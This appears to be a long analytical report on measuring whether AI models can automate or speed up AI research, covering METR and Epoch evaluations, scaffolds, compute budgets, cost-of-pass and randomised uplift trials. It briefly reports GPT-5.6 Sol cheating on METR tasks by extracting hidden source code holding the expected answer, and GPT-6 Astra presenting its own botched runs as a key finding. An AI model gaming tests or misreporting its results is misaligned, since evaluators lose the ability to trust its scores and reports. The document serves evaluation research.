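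For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Both questions concern acceleration, and testing what a model can do alone measures that only indirectly. METR also said that it had not designed the work to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so a developer cannot cite the result as certification that the model is below one.

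The other evaluations also have limits. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, supplemented by its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, though METR approved the final versions. METR based its view of Mythos 5.2 mainly on the NanoGPT result, the questionnaire and the interview, and it refers readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. The conclusion that Mythos 5.2 probably can't fully automate AI research is therefore an informed judgement that no test score establishes by itself.

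### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of artificial tasks by testing six models on 11 tasks based on its staff's regular work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In Hong's November round, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short, although they led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

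A model that scores 65% may be able to do much less than 65% of the job. If a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. With a 95% chance per requirement, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. Scores on such a test can therefore rise for a long time before any work becomes acceptable, and then most of it may become acceptable quickly.

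The requirements that models failed were often the important ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A junior researcher could make the same mistake, but a colleague would probably ask why so many answers were missing.

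Epoch's result also understates how much of its work AI can do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If evaluators remove every task that models master, no model will ever pass, however much of the job AI can do. They should keep mastered tasks in the total and weight each by the hours staff used to spend on it. Epoch's result applies only loosely to a laboratory like Anthropic or OpenAI, because Epoch studies AI but doesn't build leading models, and 11 tasks are a small sample.

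### From tasks to the job

If a model had a fair chance at an essential task and failed, it cannot fully replace the researcher. To conclude that a model can replace the researcher, the evaluator needs evidence on every essential part of the job, and evidence on four of those parts is usually missing.

Tests that give the model a research problem don't measure whether it can choose one. This makes the model look more autonomous than it is, since models were weak at planning useful research in both METR's evaluation-design task and Epoch's trial. A developer could test this skill directly by mixing the model's proposals with proposals from its staff, having senior researchers pick the best without knowing who wrote them, and running the chosen experiments.

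With an automatic scorer, the evaluator also knows whether the work succeeded, which is often the hardest thing to find out in research. Leaving out unclear results also makes the model look better than it is. Mythos 5 chose poor measures and GPT-6 Astra misread an experiment, and neither failure would occur in a test with a clear score.

A model's success on long projects is harder to predict from short tasks. Suppose the invented model with an eight-hour horizon is given a project that takes a person 160 hours. If the project behaves like one long task, the curve gives the model about a 10% chance of success. If it consists of 20 eight-hour tasks that must all succeed at the first attempt, the chance is about one in a million. The actual chance depends on how well the model notices and repairs its own mistakes, which only a long test can measure. Leaving out long projects usually makes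 a model look more autonomous than it is. It can make the model look less autonomous than it is if the company divides the work into short pieces that are easy to check, because the model can then retry each piece until it passes.

Leaving other people out of a test may overstate or understate what a model can do. Researchers have to coordinate, persuade colleagues and adapt when someone changes the plan, and a model working alone avoids all of this. But it also can't ask anyone what an ambiguous instruction means, so it may fail a task it would have completed after a two-minute conversation.

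Most of these omissions make models look more capable of replacing researchers than they are. A low score in a well-run test is therefore strong evidence that a model is below a replacement threshold, but a high score only justifies testing the missing parts. Developers should specify those further tests in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose model scores well could keep citing the omissions indefinitely as a reason not to act.

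### What a score implies about uplift

A low autonomy score does little to predict uplift. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours, and the model's draft is unacceptable as it stands, so it counts as a failure in the autonomy score. If the researcher needs one hour to check the draft and three to repair it, the job takes four hours and the uplift is 2. If the repairs take seven hours, the job still takes eight hours and there is no uplift.

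METR's results for one model show that what a model can do alone can be a poor guide to how much it speeds up researchers. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate a research project lasting several weeks. But in its trial on a fixed research task, people using Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, were 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6.

A high score guarantees uplift only on work that resembles the test, which may be a small share of what a team does. To estimate uplift from the score, an evaluator also needs to know how long people spend checking the model's work and how much of their own work they give it.

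## How scaffolds, tools and computing budgets change the result

Whoever runs a model picks a scaffold, connects tools and data, sets a spending limit and decides how many agents to start. They may have months of practice or none. Each of these factors affects both the autonomy score and the uplift, so a threshold can only apply to a model in a particular set-up.

### The scaffold

METR (2026) found no clear gain in autonomy scores from scaffolds that companies had tuned for their own models. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the two general-purpose scaffolds METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7%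 of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the measurements were too noisy to rule out a moderate one.

The scaffold can change a model's cost much more than its score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. The same model's pass rate varied by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens (pieces of text the model reads and writes) per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. That difference could decide whether a model meets a threshold with a cost limit.

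Commercial scaffolds may help a team more than their autonomy scores suggest, because people mostly use them interactively. At the end of many of METR's runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, although no user was there to respond. Such offers don't help in an autonomy test, but they could save a researcher a step.

### Tools and data

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only an agent's computing resources could shift its coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. Tools can also inflate a score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, an agent that starts from an old record and has internet access might look up the faster records that followed.

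Uplift depends on what the agent can access without a person's help. If an agent cuts a researcher's time on a job from four hours to two, the uplift is 2. If the agent can't open the laboratory's data and the researcher has to spend another hour supplying files, the uplift falls to 1.33.

### Spending per task

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best models had an 80% time horizon on hacking tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the larger token budget raised the horizon by as much as about 13 months of progress would.

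A fixed token budget rules out the longest tasks first. In AISI's data, an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Other kinds of work benefit less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the computing budget on five benchmarks from the top of evaluators' typical range to a much higher limit.

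| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

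The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their typical budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. Medical advice hardly improved even with 625 times the budget, probably because a model can't test its advice the way it can run code. AI research includes both work that a model can test and work that it can't, so a larger budget should help more with optimising code than with judging a research direction.

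Researchers usually measure uplift in human hours, so it can rise with spending on models even when each result costs more. A trial that limits participants to $50 of model use a day will probably understate the uplift at a laboratory whose researchers each use hundreds of dollars' worth a day, as many at OpenAI do.

### Agents in parallel

An evaluator can use a computing budget for one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least where the agent had to work in a persistent environment, such as a codebase. On a long project, unfinished work from separate attempts doesn't combine into a finished project.

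Time per task, the usual measure of uplift, also becomes hard to interpret when developers run several agents at once, as METR (2026) noted in February. For example, a task might take a developer two hours by hand and three hours with an agent, but only 40 minutes of those three hours need the developer's attention. Time per task shows a slowdown, but a developer who runs three agents at once finishes three tasks in three hours instead of six, an uplift of 2. More agents can raise the uplift to at most 3, because each task still needs 40 minutes of attention.

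### The user's practice

An autonomy test also has a user, the evaluator who writes the instructions, and vague instructions can make a capable model fail. Practice with the tool plausibly matters more for uplift, but the evidence is mostly observational. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people who understood their task succeeded about twice as often as novices, but the two groups may have chosen different tasks. METR randomly assigned participants in its fixed-task trial to different models, not to different amounts of training, so the result can't isolate the effect of practice. An evaluator could measure that effect by giving half the participants a month with the tool before the trial.

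### RE-Bench and the models since

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, showed how much a comparison between agents and people depends on the budget. It has seven research engineering tasks:

- make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does
- write fast code for a calculation on a graphics processor
- repair a language model whose word representations are scrambled
- predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments
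- build a language model without operations such as division
- train GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions
- write a scaffold that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents could split their time into several short attempts and keep the best score. This helped them because they worked fast but made little progress after their early gains. A developer that tested only at two hours would have concluded that AI had overtaken its engineers in 2024.

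Most tests of this kind are now too easy for newer models. METR's original time-horizon suite included RE-Bench tasks, and METR (2026) reports that by January 2026 the enlarged suite had few tasks that the newest models could not do.

METR then looked for the crossover on a harder problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to cut training time. People had already put roughly $250,000 of labour into it and found the easy improvements. METR gave agents up to $10,000 each and estimated their *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. It put the horizon at zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 cut training time by only about 1%, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

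These horizons depend on METR's estimate that a 1% improvement costs $2,500 of human labour. At $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The ranking of models is therefore more useful than the dollar figures.

The Decoder noted that METR's study also left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Later models do well with budgets at which the 2024 agents fell behind. With up to 12 hours per task, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). In those tasks, the agents started from working programs, so they did not have to choose a problem.

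### Was the model working alone?

People contributed a good deal to the NanoGPT runs that METR describes as autonomous. They wrote the scaffold, including prompts that kept agents from stopping early. They also reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times to find out which were just noise. The contest's maintainer then judged that about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to merge.

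A workable rule is to ask whether people would have to help again on the next task. A scaffold that works unchanged on new tasks is part of the model's set-up, because the company can reuse it without more human work. If someone adapts the scaffold or splits up the work for each task, the result belongs to the model and that person together. Evaluators should apply the rule to tasks that the scaffold's designers haven't seen, since a designer can build the solution to a familiar task into the prompts.

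Much of a model's score can come from choosing among its outputs. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. The extra submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they weren't. Even for the lower figure, a question counted as solved if any submission was correct, and identifying the correct submission requires someone who already knows the answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

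A model is still working alone if a program can choose among its results in real research, for example by timing each version of a training script, but not if the choice takes a researcher's judgement. Suppose a person spends 18 minutes splitting up an eight-hour task and 30 minutes choosing among the agents' results. The autonomy score for that task should be zero, but the uplift in human working time is 10, because the person spent 48 minutes instead of eight hours. Readers can work out both figures if a report gives the human minutes.

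| Item | What a report must state |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Model version, active safeguards, scaffold version, and any changes made for particular tasks |
| Tools | Data, internet access and processors available to the agent |
| Human minutes per task | Time for instructions, help during the work, checking and repairs, each listed separately |
| Retries | Attempts per task, agents running at once, and any feedback between attempts |
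| Selection | Who or what picked the result, and whether they knew the right answer |
| Cost | Tokens, experiments and human time, including failed attempts |
| Budget | The limit per task, and whether scores were still rising when agents reached it |
| Users, for uplift | Their experience with the tool and with the kind of task |

### What a finished task costs

To apply a threshold's cost limit, an evaluator needs the cost of a finished task, since failed attempts cost money too. METR (2026) describes a measure called cost-of-pass:

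cost per finished task = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $60 in tokens and succeeds 25% of the time, so a finished task costs $240 on average. A researcher on $300,000 a year costs about $150 an hour, so a four-hour task costs $600 in salary, and the model looks 60% cheaper.

But someone has to check which attempts succeeded. If each check takes half an hour, it adds $75 to every attempt. A finished task then costs ($60 + $75) / 0.25 = $540, which makes the model only 10% cheaper.

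Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. If they account for 80% of the model's bill, each attempt costs $300 before checking. With $75 of checking per attempt and a 25% success rate, a finished task costs ($300 + $75) / 0.25 = $1,500. This is 2.5 times the researcher's $600 salary cost, which is within Anthropic's fivefold limit but probably not "roughly comparable", as Google DeepMind requires. The researcher may also need experiments. If those cost $400, the human total is $1,000 and the ratio falls to 1.5. A threshold should therefore specify that both the model's and the researcher's costs include experiments.

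Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate works only if every retry has the same 25% chance. If the model instead solves a quarter of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, paying for more retries won't help. An evaluator should therefore calculate the cost separately for each kind of task.

A model can also cross a cost limit just because computing gets cheaper, so developers should repeat the calculation when prices fall, including for models they have already cleared.

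### Guarding against weak elicitation

A test score doesn't rule out that the model could have done better. The simplest precaution is to raise the computing budget until the score stops improving. When results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed, so a shortage of tokens probably didn't explain the result.

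Some testers knowingly set computing budgets below the plateau. AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold understate what models can do. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap is useful for comparing models, but a developer shouldn't use the resulting horizon to argue that a model is below a threshold.

Testers also read the records of failed runs, since a fault in the test can look like a weakness in the model. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use. A model that refuses a task may well be able to do it, so testers need a version without the safeguards that cause refusals.

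Developers can help with this. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without such safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. METR's time-horizon estimate still depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so testers who try several prompts should compare scores after removing the runs in which the model cheated.

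### Why outside tests can understate both quantities

A laboratory can connect agents to its own codebase, its records of past experiments and far more computing power than an outside tester can afford. The product scaffolds that METR tried made little difference, so the laboratory's advantage in autonomy probably comes more from data and computing power than from a better scaffold.

An uplift trial run outside the laboratory doesn't include the laboratory's tools or its researchers. The trial's participants may be seeing the codebase for the first time, while the laboratory's researchers know theirs well and have had months to learn which work to delegate. Outsiders can't yet estimate how much the trial's result differs from the speedup inside the laboratory, partly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

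A developer could measure the gap between outside and internal results by repeating the outside test with its internal tools and staff. If a model passes 40% of the tasks in the outside test and 60% in the internal one, the outside score is too low to use in a decision about internal research. An outside evaluator should supervise the internal test, because a developer close to a threshold has a reason not to try hard to raise the model's score.

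## Measuring uplift with and without AI

A randomised trial measures uplift more reliably than comparing researchers who use a model heavily with those who don't, because the heavy users may have been faster to begin with. It is also more reliable than comparing a team's output before and after it adopts the model, since the team may also have hired people or changed projects. The trial randomly assigns which tasks people do with AI, so the tasks done with and without it are equally hard on average. If the tasks done with AI take half as long, and the trial is large enough to rule out luck, AI caused the difference.

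### How the trial works

METR's version randomises tasks rather than people, so each participant works both with and without AI.

1. Participants list tasks from their real work.
2. They predict how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A computer assigns each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", as if by tossing a coin.
4. Participants do the tasks and record their time, while the organisers check for forbidden AI use.
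5. The organisers estimate the ratio between the times in the two groups.

Listing the tasks in advance prevents AI from changing what the trial counts. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* found 187 markers of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, and AI can raise some of them without helping anyone finish sooner. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Counting lines of code would have suggested that AI made them more productive, even though they took longer to finish.

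METR estimates the ratio by fitting this formula to the results:

log(*T*) = α + β × *A* + δ × log(*F*) + ε

*T* is the time a task took, and *A* is 1 if the participant could use AI and 0 otherwise. *F* is how long the participant predicted the task would take without AI, and ε covers everything else that affected the time. The ratio of time with AI to time without it is e^β, so the uplift is 1/e^β. Because the formula uses logarithms, halving the time counts equally on a 20-minute task and a ten-hour one.

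Including *F* corrects for chance differences in task difficulty between the groups. In METR's first trial, the tasks assigned to the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Simply dividing the average times gave a 34% slowdown with AI, while the formula gave 19%.

Randomisation doesn't protect a trial from every problem that arises after assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several AI-specific threats, including secret AI use in the no-AI group. Suppose AI halves the time for two-hour tasks, but participants secretly use it on a fifth of the tasks they should do by hand. The average time in the no-AI group falls to 1.8 hours, so the measured uplift is 1.8 times instead of 2. Gains can also spread between colleagues. If someone uses AI to improve a tool the whole team shares, the no-AI tasks get faster too, which hides part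 of the benefit.

A company may also update the model during the trial. The result then describes a mixture of two models, but a threshold usually applies to one, so organisers need to fix the model version in advance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and, in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, identified mid-trial updates as a problem with few precedents in other fields.

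### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran between February and June 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

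The developers completed 246 tasks that took about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 0.84.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They thought a task that took 100 minutes by hand took 80 with AI, but it actually took 119. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, so their mistake was specifically about AI's effect.

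METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so may have overused it. They knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and much of the relevant knowledge was unwritten, so the AI didn't have it. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Several of these conditions also apply to a researcher working on a laboratory's main codebase. They apply less to someone writing a short script for a new experiment, who could well benefit from the same tools.

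METR found little evidence that the study's design caused the slowdown. It checked 54 screen recordings of no-AI tasks and found AI use in three. Times taken from the recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the times developers reported. Developers who completed every task they had committed to were 21% slower with AI, so unfinished tasks don't explain the result.

The trial's statistical evidence was weaker than the attention it received might suggest. An interval from 2% to 39% corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, so if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a limit of 0.005 for new causal claims.

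Results for subgroups were weaker still. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that inexperience with the tool might explain the slowdown. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their experience and used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks reduced the group's speedup to roughly zero.

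### The repeat from August 2025

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
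| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

AI seems to have begun saving time, but both of the later intervals include zero. Their most favourable ends correspond to uplifts of 1.6 and 1.2, so the results, taken at face value, put these developers well short of a threshold of 2.

METR doesn't take the figures at face value, mainly because of who and what was missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so if they are right about their gains, the trial understates the speedup.

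Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. This also makes the measured speedup too small, and a few missing tasks can matter a great deal. Suppose a developer has ten tasks:

- Eight take 2 hours by hand and 1.6 hours with AI.
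- Two take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI.

METR's formula gives an uplift of about 1.9 if the developer submits all ten tasks, and 1.25 if the developer withholds the two long ones. Measured by total hours, the uplift is 3.3, because the ten tasks take 56 hours by hand and 16.8 with AI. The formula gives a lower figure for the same ten tasks because it weights them equally, even though the two long ones account for most of the hours. A threshold for how much a team gets done should therefore use total hours as well as the average percentage change.

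METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. In an outside reanalysis of the submitted tasks, AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the others, a modest difference in the expected direction. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after trying alternatives, so the comparison is rough. It also can't show how much AI would have saved on tasks that nobody submitted.

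METR considered most of the remaining problems less severe, and they don't all push the result the same way.

| Problem | Effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because less money persuades fewer keen AI users to work without it |
| Some developers left no-AI tasks unfinished, and one finished none | Too small if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
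| Developers did other work while agents ran | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they forgot brief checks on the agent |
| The quality of the finished work differed | Too small if AI work came with more tests and documentation, too large if the code was worse |
| Developers chose tasks that suited agents | Too large as a guide to the value of their work |

Timing each job will get even harder as people run more agents at once. Screen recordings could show how long the developer focused on each job, but someone would have to label the recordings.

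On balance, METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. Because a trial with these problems probably underestimates the speedup, a large measured speedup is good evidence that the model has crossed an uplift threshold, but a developer shouldn't use a small one to rule that out.

### Keeping people in the no-AI group

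METR points out that the no-AI group becomes more expensive as models improve, because the work takes longer by hand than with AI. At $150 an hour, the 20-hour task above costs $3,000 without AI and $300 with it. Low pay drives away the people whose gains matter most. METR's proposed remedies include shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and fixed-task trials, in which everyone does the same task.

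Organisers could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But people who dislike doing half their work without AI would probably dislike doing all of it that way even more, so more of them would refuse to take part. The trial would also need more participants, because people differ in speed and each person's work with AI could not be compared with their own work without it.

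Using the previous model as the baseline removes the need for a no-AI group, but the forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* points out a bias in this design. AI companies train new models on the work that engineers do now, especially where success is easy to check. If evaluators also choose tasks from current work that are easy to check, they will find a larger speedup than engineers get in the rest of their work.

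*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial that avoided refusals by using the paper's own authors as participants. The five participants tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each attempted five papers by hand and five with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, with papers and methods assigned at random. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with Codex (p ≈ 0.002).

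The real difference was probably larger, because participants had to stop after three hours and an attempt that would have taken six was recorded as three. They reached that limit in five of the 25 attempts by hand and in none of the attempts with the agent.

In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, a person started it and it then did all the work. The recorded time was therefore mostly the agent's running time, during which a researcher could have done something else. The uplift could have been far more than 2.11 if only human working time had been counted. When a model needs this little help, a trial of people using it is close to a test of what the model can do alone.

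Nadgir and colleagues didn't verify that the reproductions were correct, and all five participants had experience of this kind of work. Each task also named the result to reproduce, so participants didn't have to choose what to investigate.

### How much another trial could differ

METR's first trial found an uplift of 0.84, and the trial on reproducing papers found 2.11. These results don't contradict each other, because the trials used different models, people and tasks. But given the gap, it's unclear how far one trial's result would apply to another group of people, even with the same tools. A confidence interval doesn't help here, because it covers only chance variation within the trial.

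A later reanalysis of METR's first trial tried to account for variation between trials. It treated the result as the sum of three parts: the average effect of AI across all settings, a deviation due to this trial's setting, and chance. One trial can't show how large such deviations usually are, so the analyst borrowed typical values from collections of trials in medicine and economics.

If results varied between trials as much as they typically do in medicine, there was a 95% chance that another trial of the same early-2025 tools would find a change in time taken between −50% and +143%. If they varied as much as is typical in economics, the range was −58% to +181%. The tools could therefore have doubled people's speed in one setting and more than halved it in another. The probability that AI slowed people down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

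These ranges are wide largely because of the analyst's assumptions, and the effects of AI tools might vary more or less between settings than those of drugs or economic policies do. The reanalysis is a reason to doubt that the slowdown among the 16 developers applied to everyone. But it hardly changed the estimate for those developers, so it is not a reason to doubt that they were slowed down.

For a threshold, a less precise trial with the laboratory's own researchers may therefore be more useful than a very precise one with outside programmers. Adding more outside programmers of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the difference in setting. An evaluator with 60 participants would learn more by dividing them among three kinds of research work than by testing them all on one.

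### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

Even a perfect trial can give different answers depending on which tasks go into it, as with the engineer who wrote more pull requests once AI had made them faster. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give exact definitions of the three measures that METR distinguishes:

uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₀ / Σ *t*₁*x*₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₁ / Σ *t*₁*x*₁

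uplift in value = *u*(*x*₁) / *u*(*x*₀)

For each kind of task, *t*₀ is the time one task takes without AI, and *t*₁ is the time it takes with AI. *x*₀ is the number of these tasks a person did before having AI, and *x*₁ is the number they do now. Σ sums over all kinds of task, and *u* is the value of the whole mix of tasks.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. An experiment is worth 10 points to the laboratory and takes 10 hours by hand or 8 with AI. A dashboard for browsing results is worth 3 points and takes 20 hours by hand or 1 with AI. The laboratory can use at most eight dashboards a week.

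Without AI, the researcher does four experiments, worth 40 points in total, and builds no dashboards, because each would take 20 hours and earn only 3 points. With AI, the researcher builds eight dashboards in 8 hours and does four experiments in the other 32, for a total of 64 points.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Four experiments take 40 hours by hand and 32 with AI | 1.25 |
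| Value | 64 points compared with 40 | 1.6 |
| New tasks | The new week's work would take 200 hours by hand and takes 40 with AI | 5 |

The laboratory has crossed a threshold of 2 only if the assessor counts new tasks. The uplift on new tasks is high because of the dashboards, which the researcher makes only because AI has made them quick to make. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and they can inflate the uplift on new tasks without limit. If a dashboard took 200 hours by hand, that uplift would be 41, but the laboratory would be no better off than before.

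A safety threshold for uplift should use the uplift in value, because the concern is how much more researchers contribute to AI progress, and METR considers value the closest of these measures to that. The uplift on old tasks leaves out useful work that is worth researchers' time only with AI, while the uplift on new tasks counts that work at the full time it would take by hand.

Uplift in value is the hardest of the three to measure, but the other two can sometimes show whether a laboratory has crossed a threshold. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the uplift in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks if people choose the most valuable mix of work and if doubling every kind of work doubles its value. Under those conditions, a laboratory has crossed a threshold of 2 if its uplift on old tasks is more than 2, and it hasn't if its uplift on new tasks is less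 than 2. In the example, the uplift is 1.25 on old tasks and 5 on new tasks, so these two measures can't show whether the laboratory has crossed the threshold.

People don't always choose the best mix of tasks. METR notes that they divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and its first trial showed how wrong their estimates can be. Suppose the researcher is so impressed by how quickly they can build dashboards with AI that they build 40 in a week and do no experiments. Only eight are useful, so the week is worth 24 points instead of 40, an uplift in value of 0.6. The laboratory is getting less done, even though the uplift is now 20 on new tasks and still 1.25 on old ones.

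The second condition also fails in the example, because a ninth dashboard is worth nothing, so the uplift in value depends on which week's work is the standard. The researcher would need 64 hours without AI to produce what they now produce in 40 hours with it, an uplift of 1.6. If the standard is the old week's work, worth 40 points, they could produce it with AI in 20.8 hours, an uplift of 1.9. For a threshold about the pace of research, 1.6 is the better figure because it measures how much more the researcher now produces in the same time.

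METR's developer trials don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. METR says participants plausibly chose a mix of tasks somewhere between what they worked on before AI tools and what they work on now, which makes the results harder to interpret. Organisers can avoid this by selecting tasks at random, either from a list of work that predates the tools, to measure uplift on old tasks, or from a record of current work, to measure uplift on new ones. Random selection also stops participants from withholding the tasks they least want to do without AI.

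A laboratory could measure value directly by randomly assigning whole weeks to be worked with or without AI. Researchers would choose their own work each week, and senior colleagues would score the results without knowing whether AI had been used. A week's work would take less effort to score than a long project, but a week may be too short to tell whether an experiment was worth doing. Tools that researchers built in an AI week would also help them in the next week without AI, so the laboratory would have to remove those tools or accept that the trial understates the gain from AI.

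## Whether uplift trials can be run before release

A large developer can run a randomised trial with its own researchers before it releases a model, but probably only a small one. A two-week trial with about 20 researchers could detect a doubling of speed on tasks that take a day. It could not show whether the speedup is above or below a threshold of 2 if the true figure is close to 2. Two weeks is also too short for the researchers to finish the longer projects that matter most.

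### What makes a trial before release difficult

Outside evaluators get little time. METR had ten business days of access to each of Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 before release. The developer has longer. METR recorded its observations about an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. But if a developer starts a trial that early and then keeps training, the trial tests a somewhat different model from the one it releases.

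Research projects often last longer than either window. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial with social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. The company gave a random 400 of them access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. By the end, those with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

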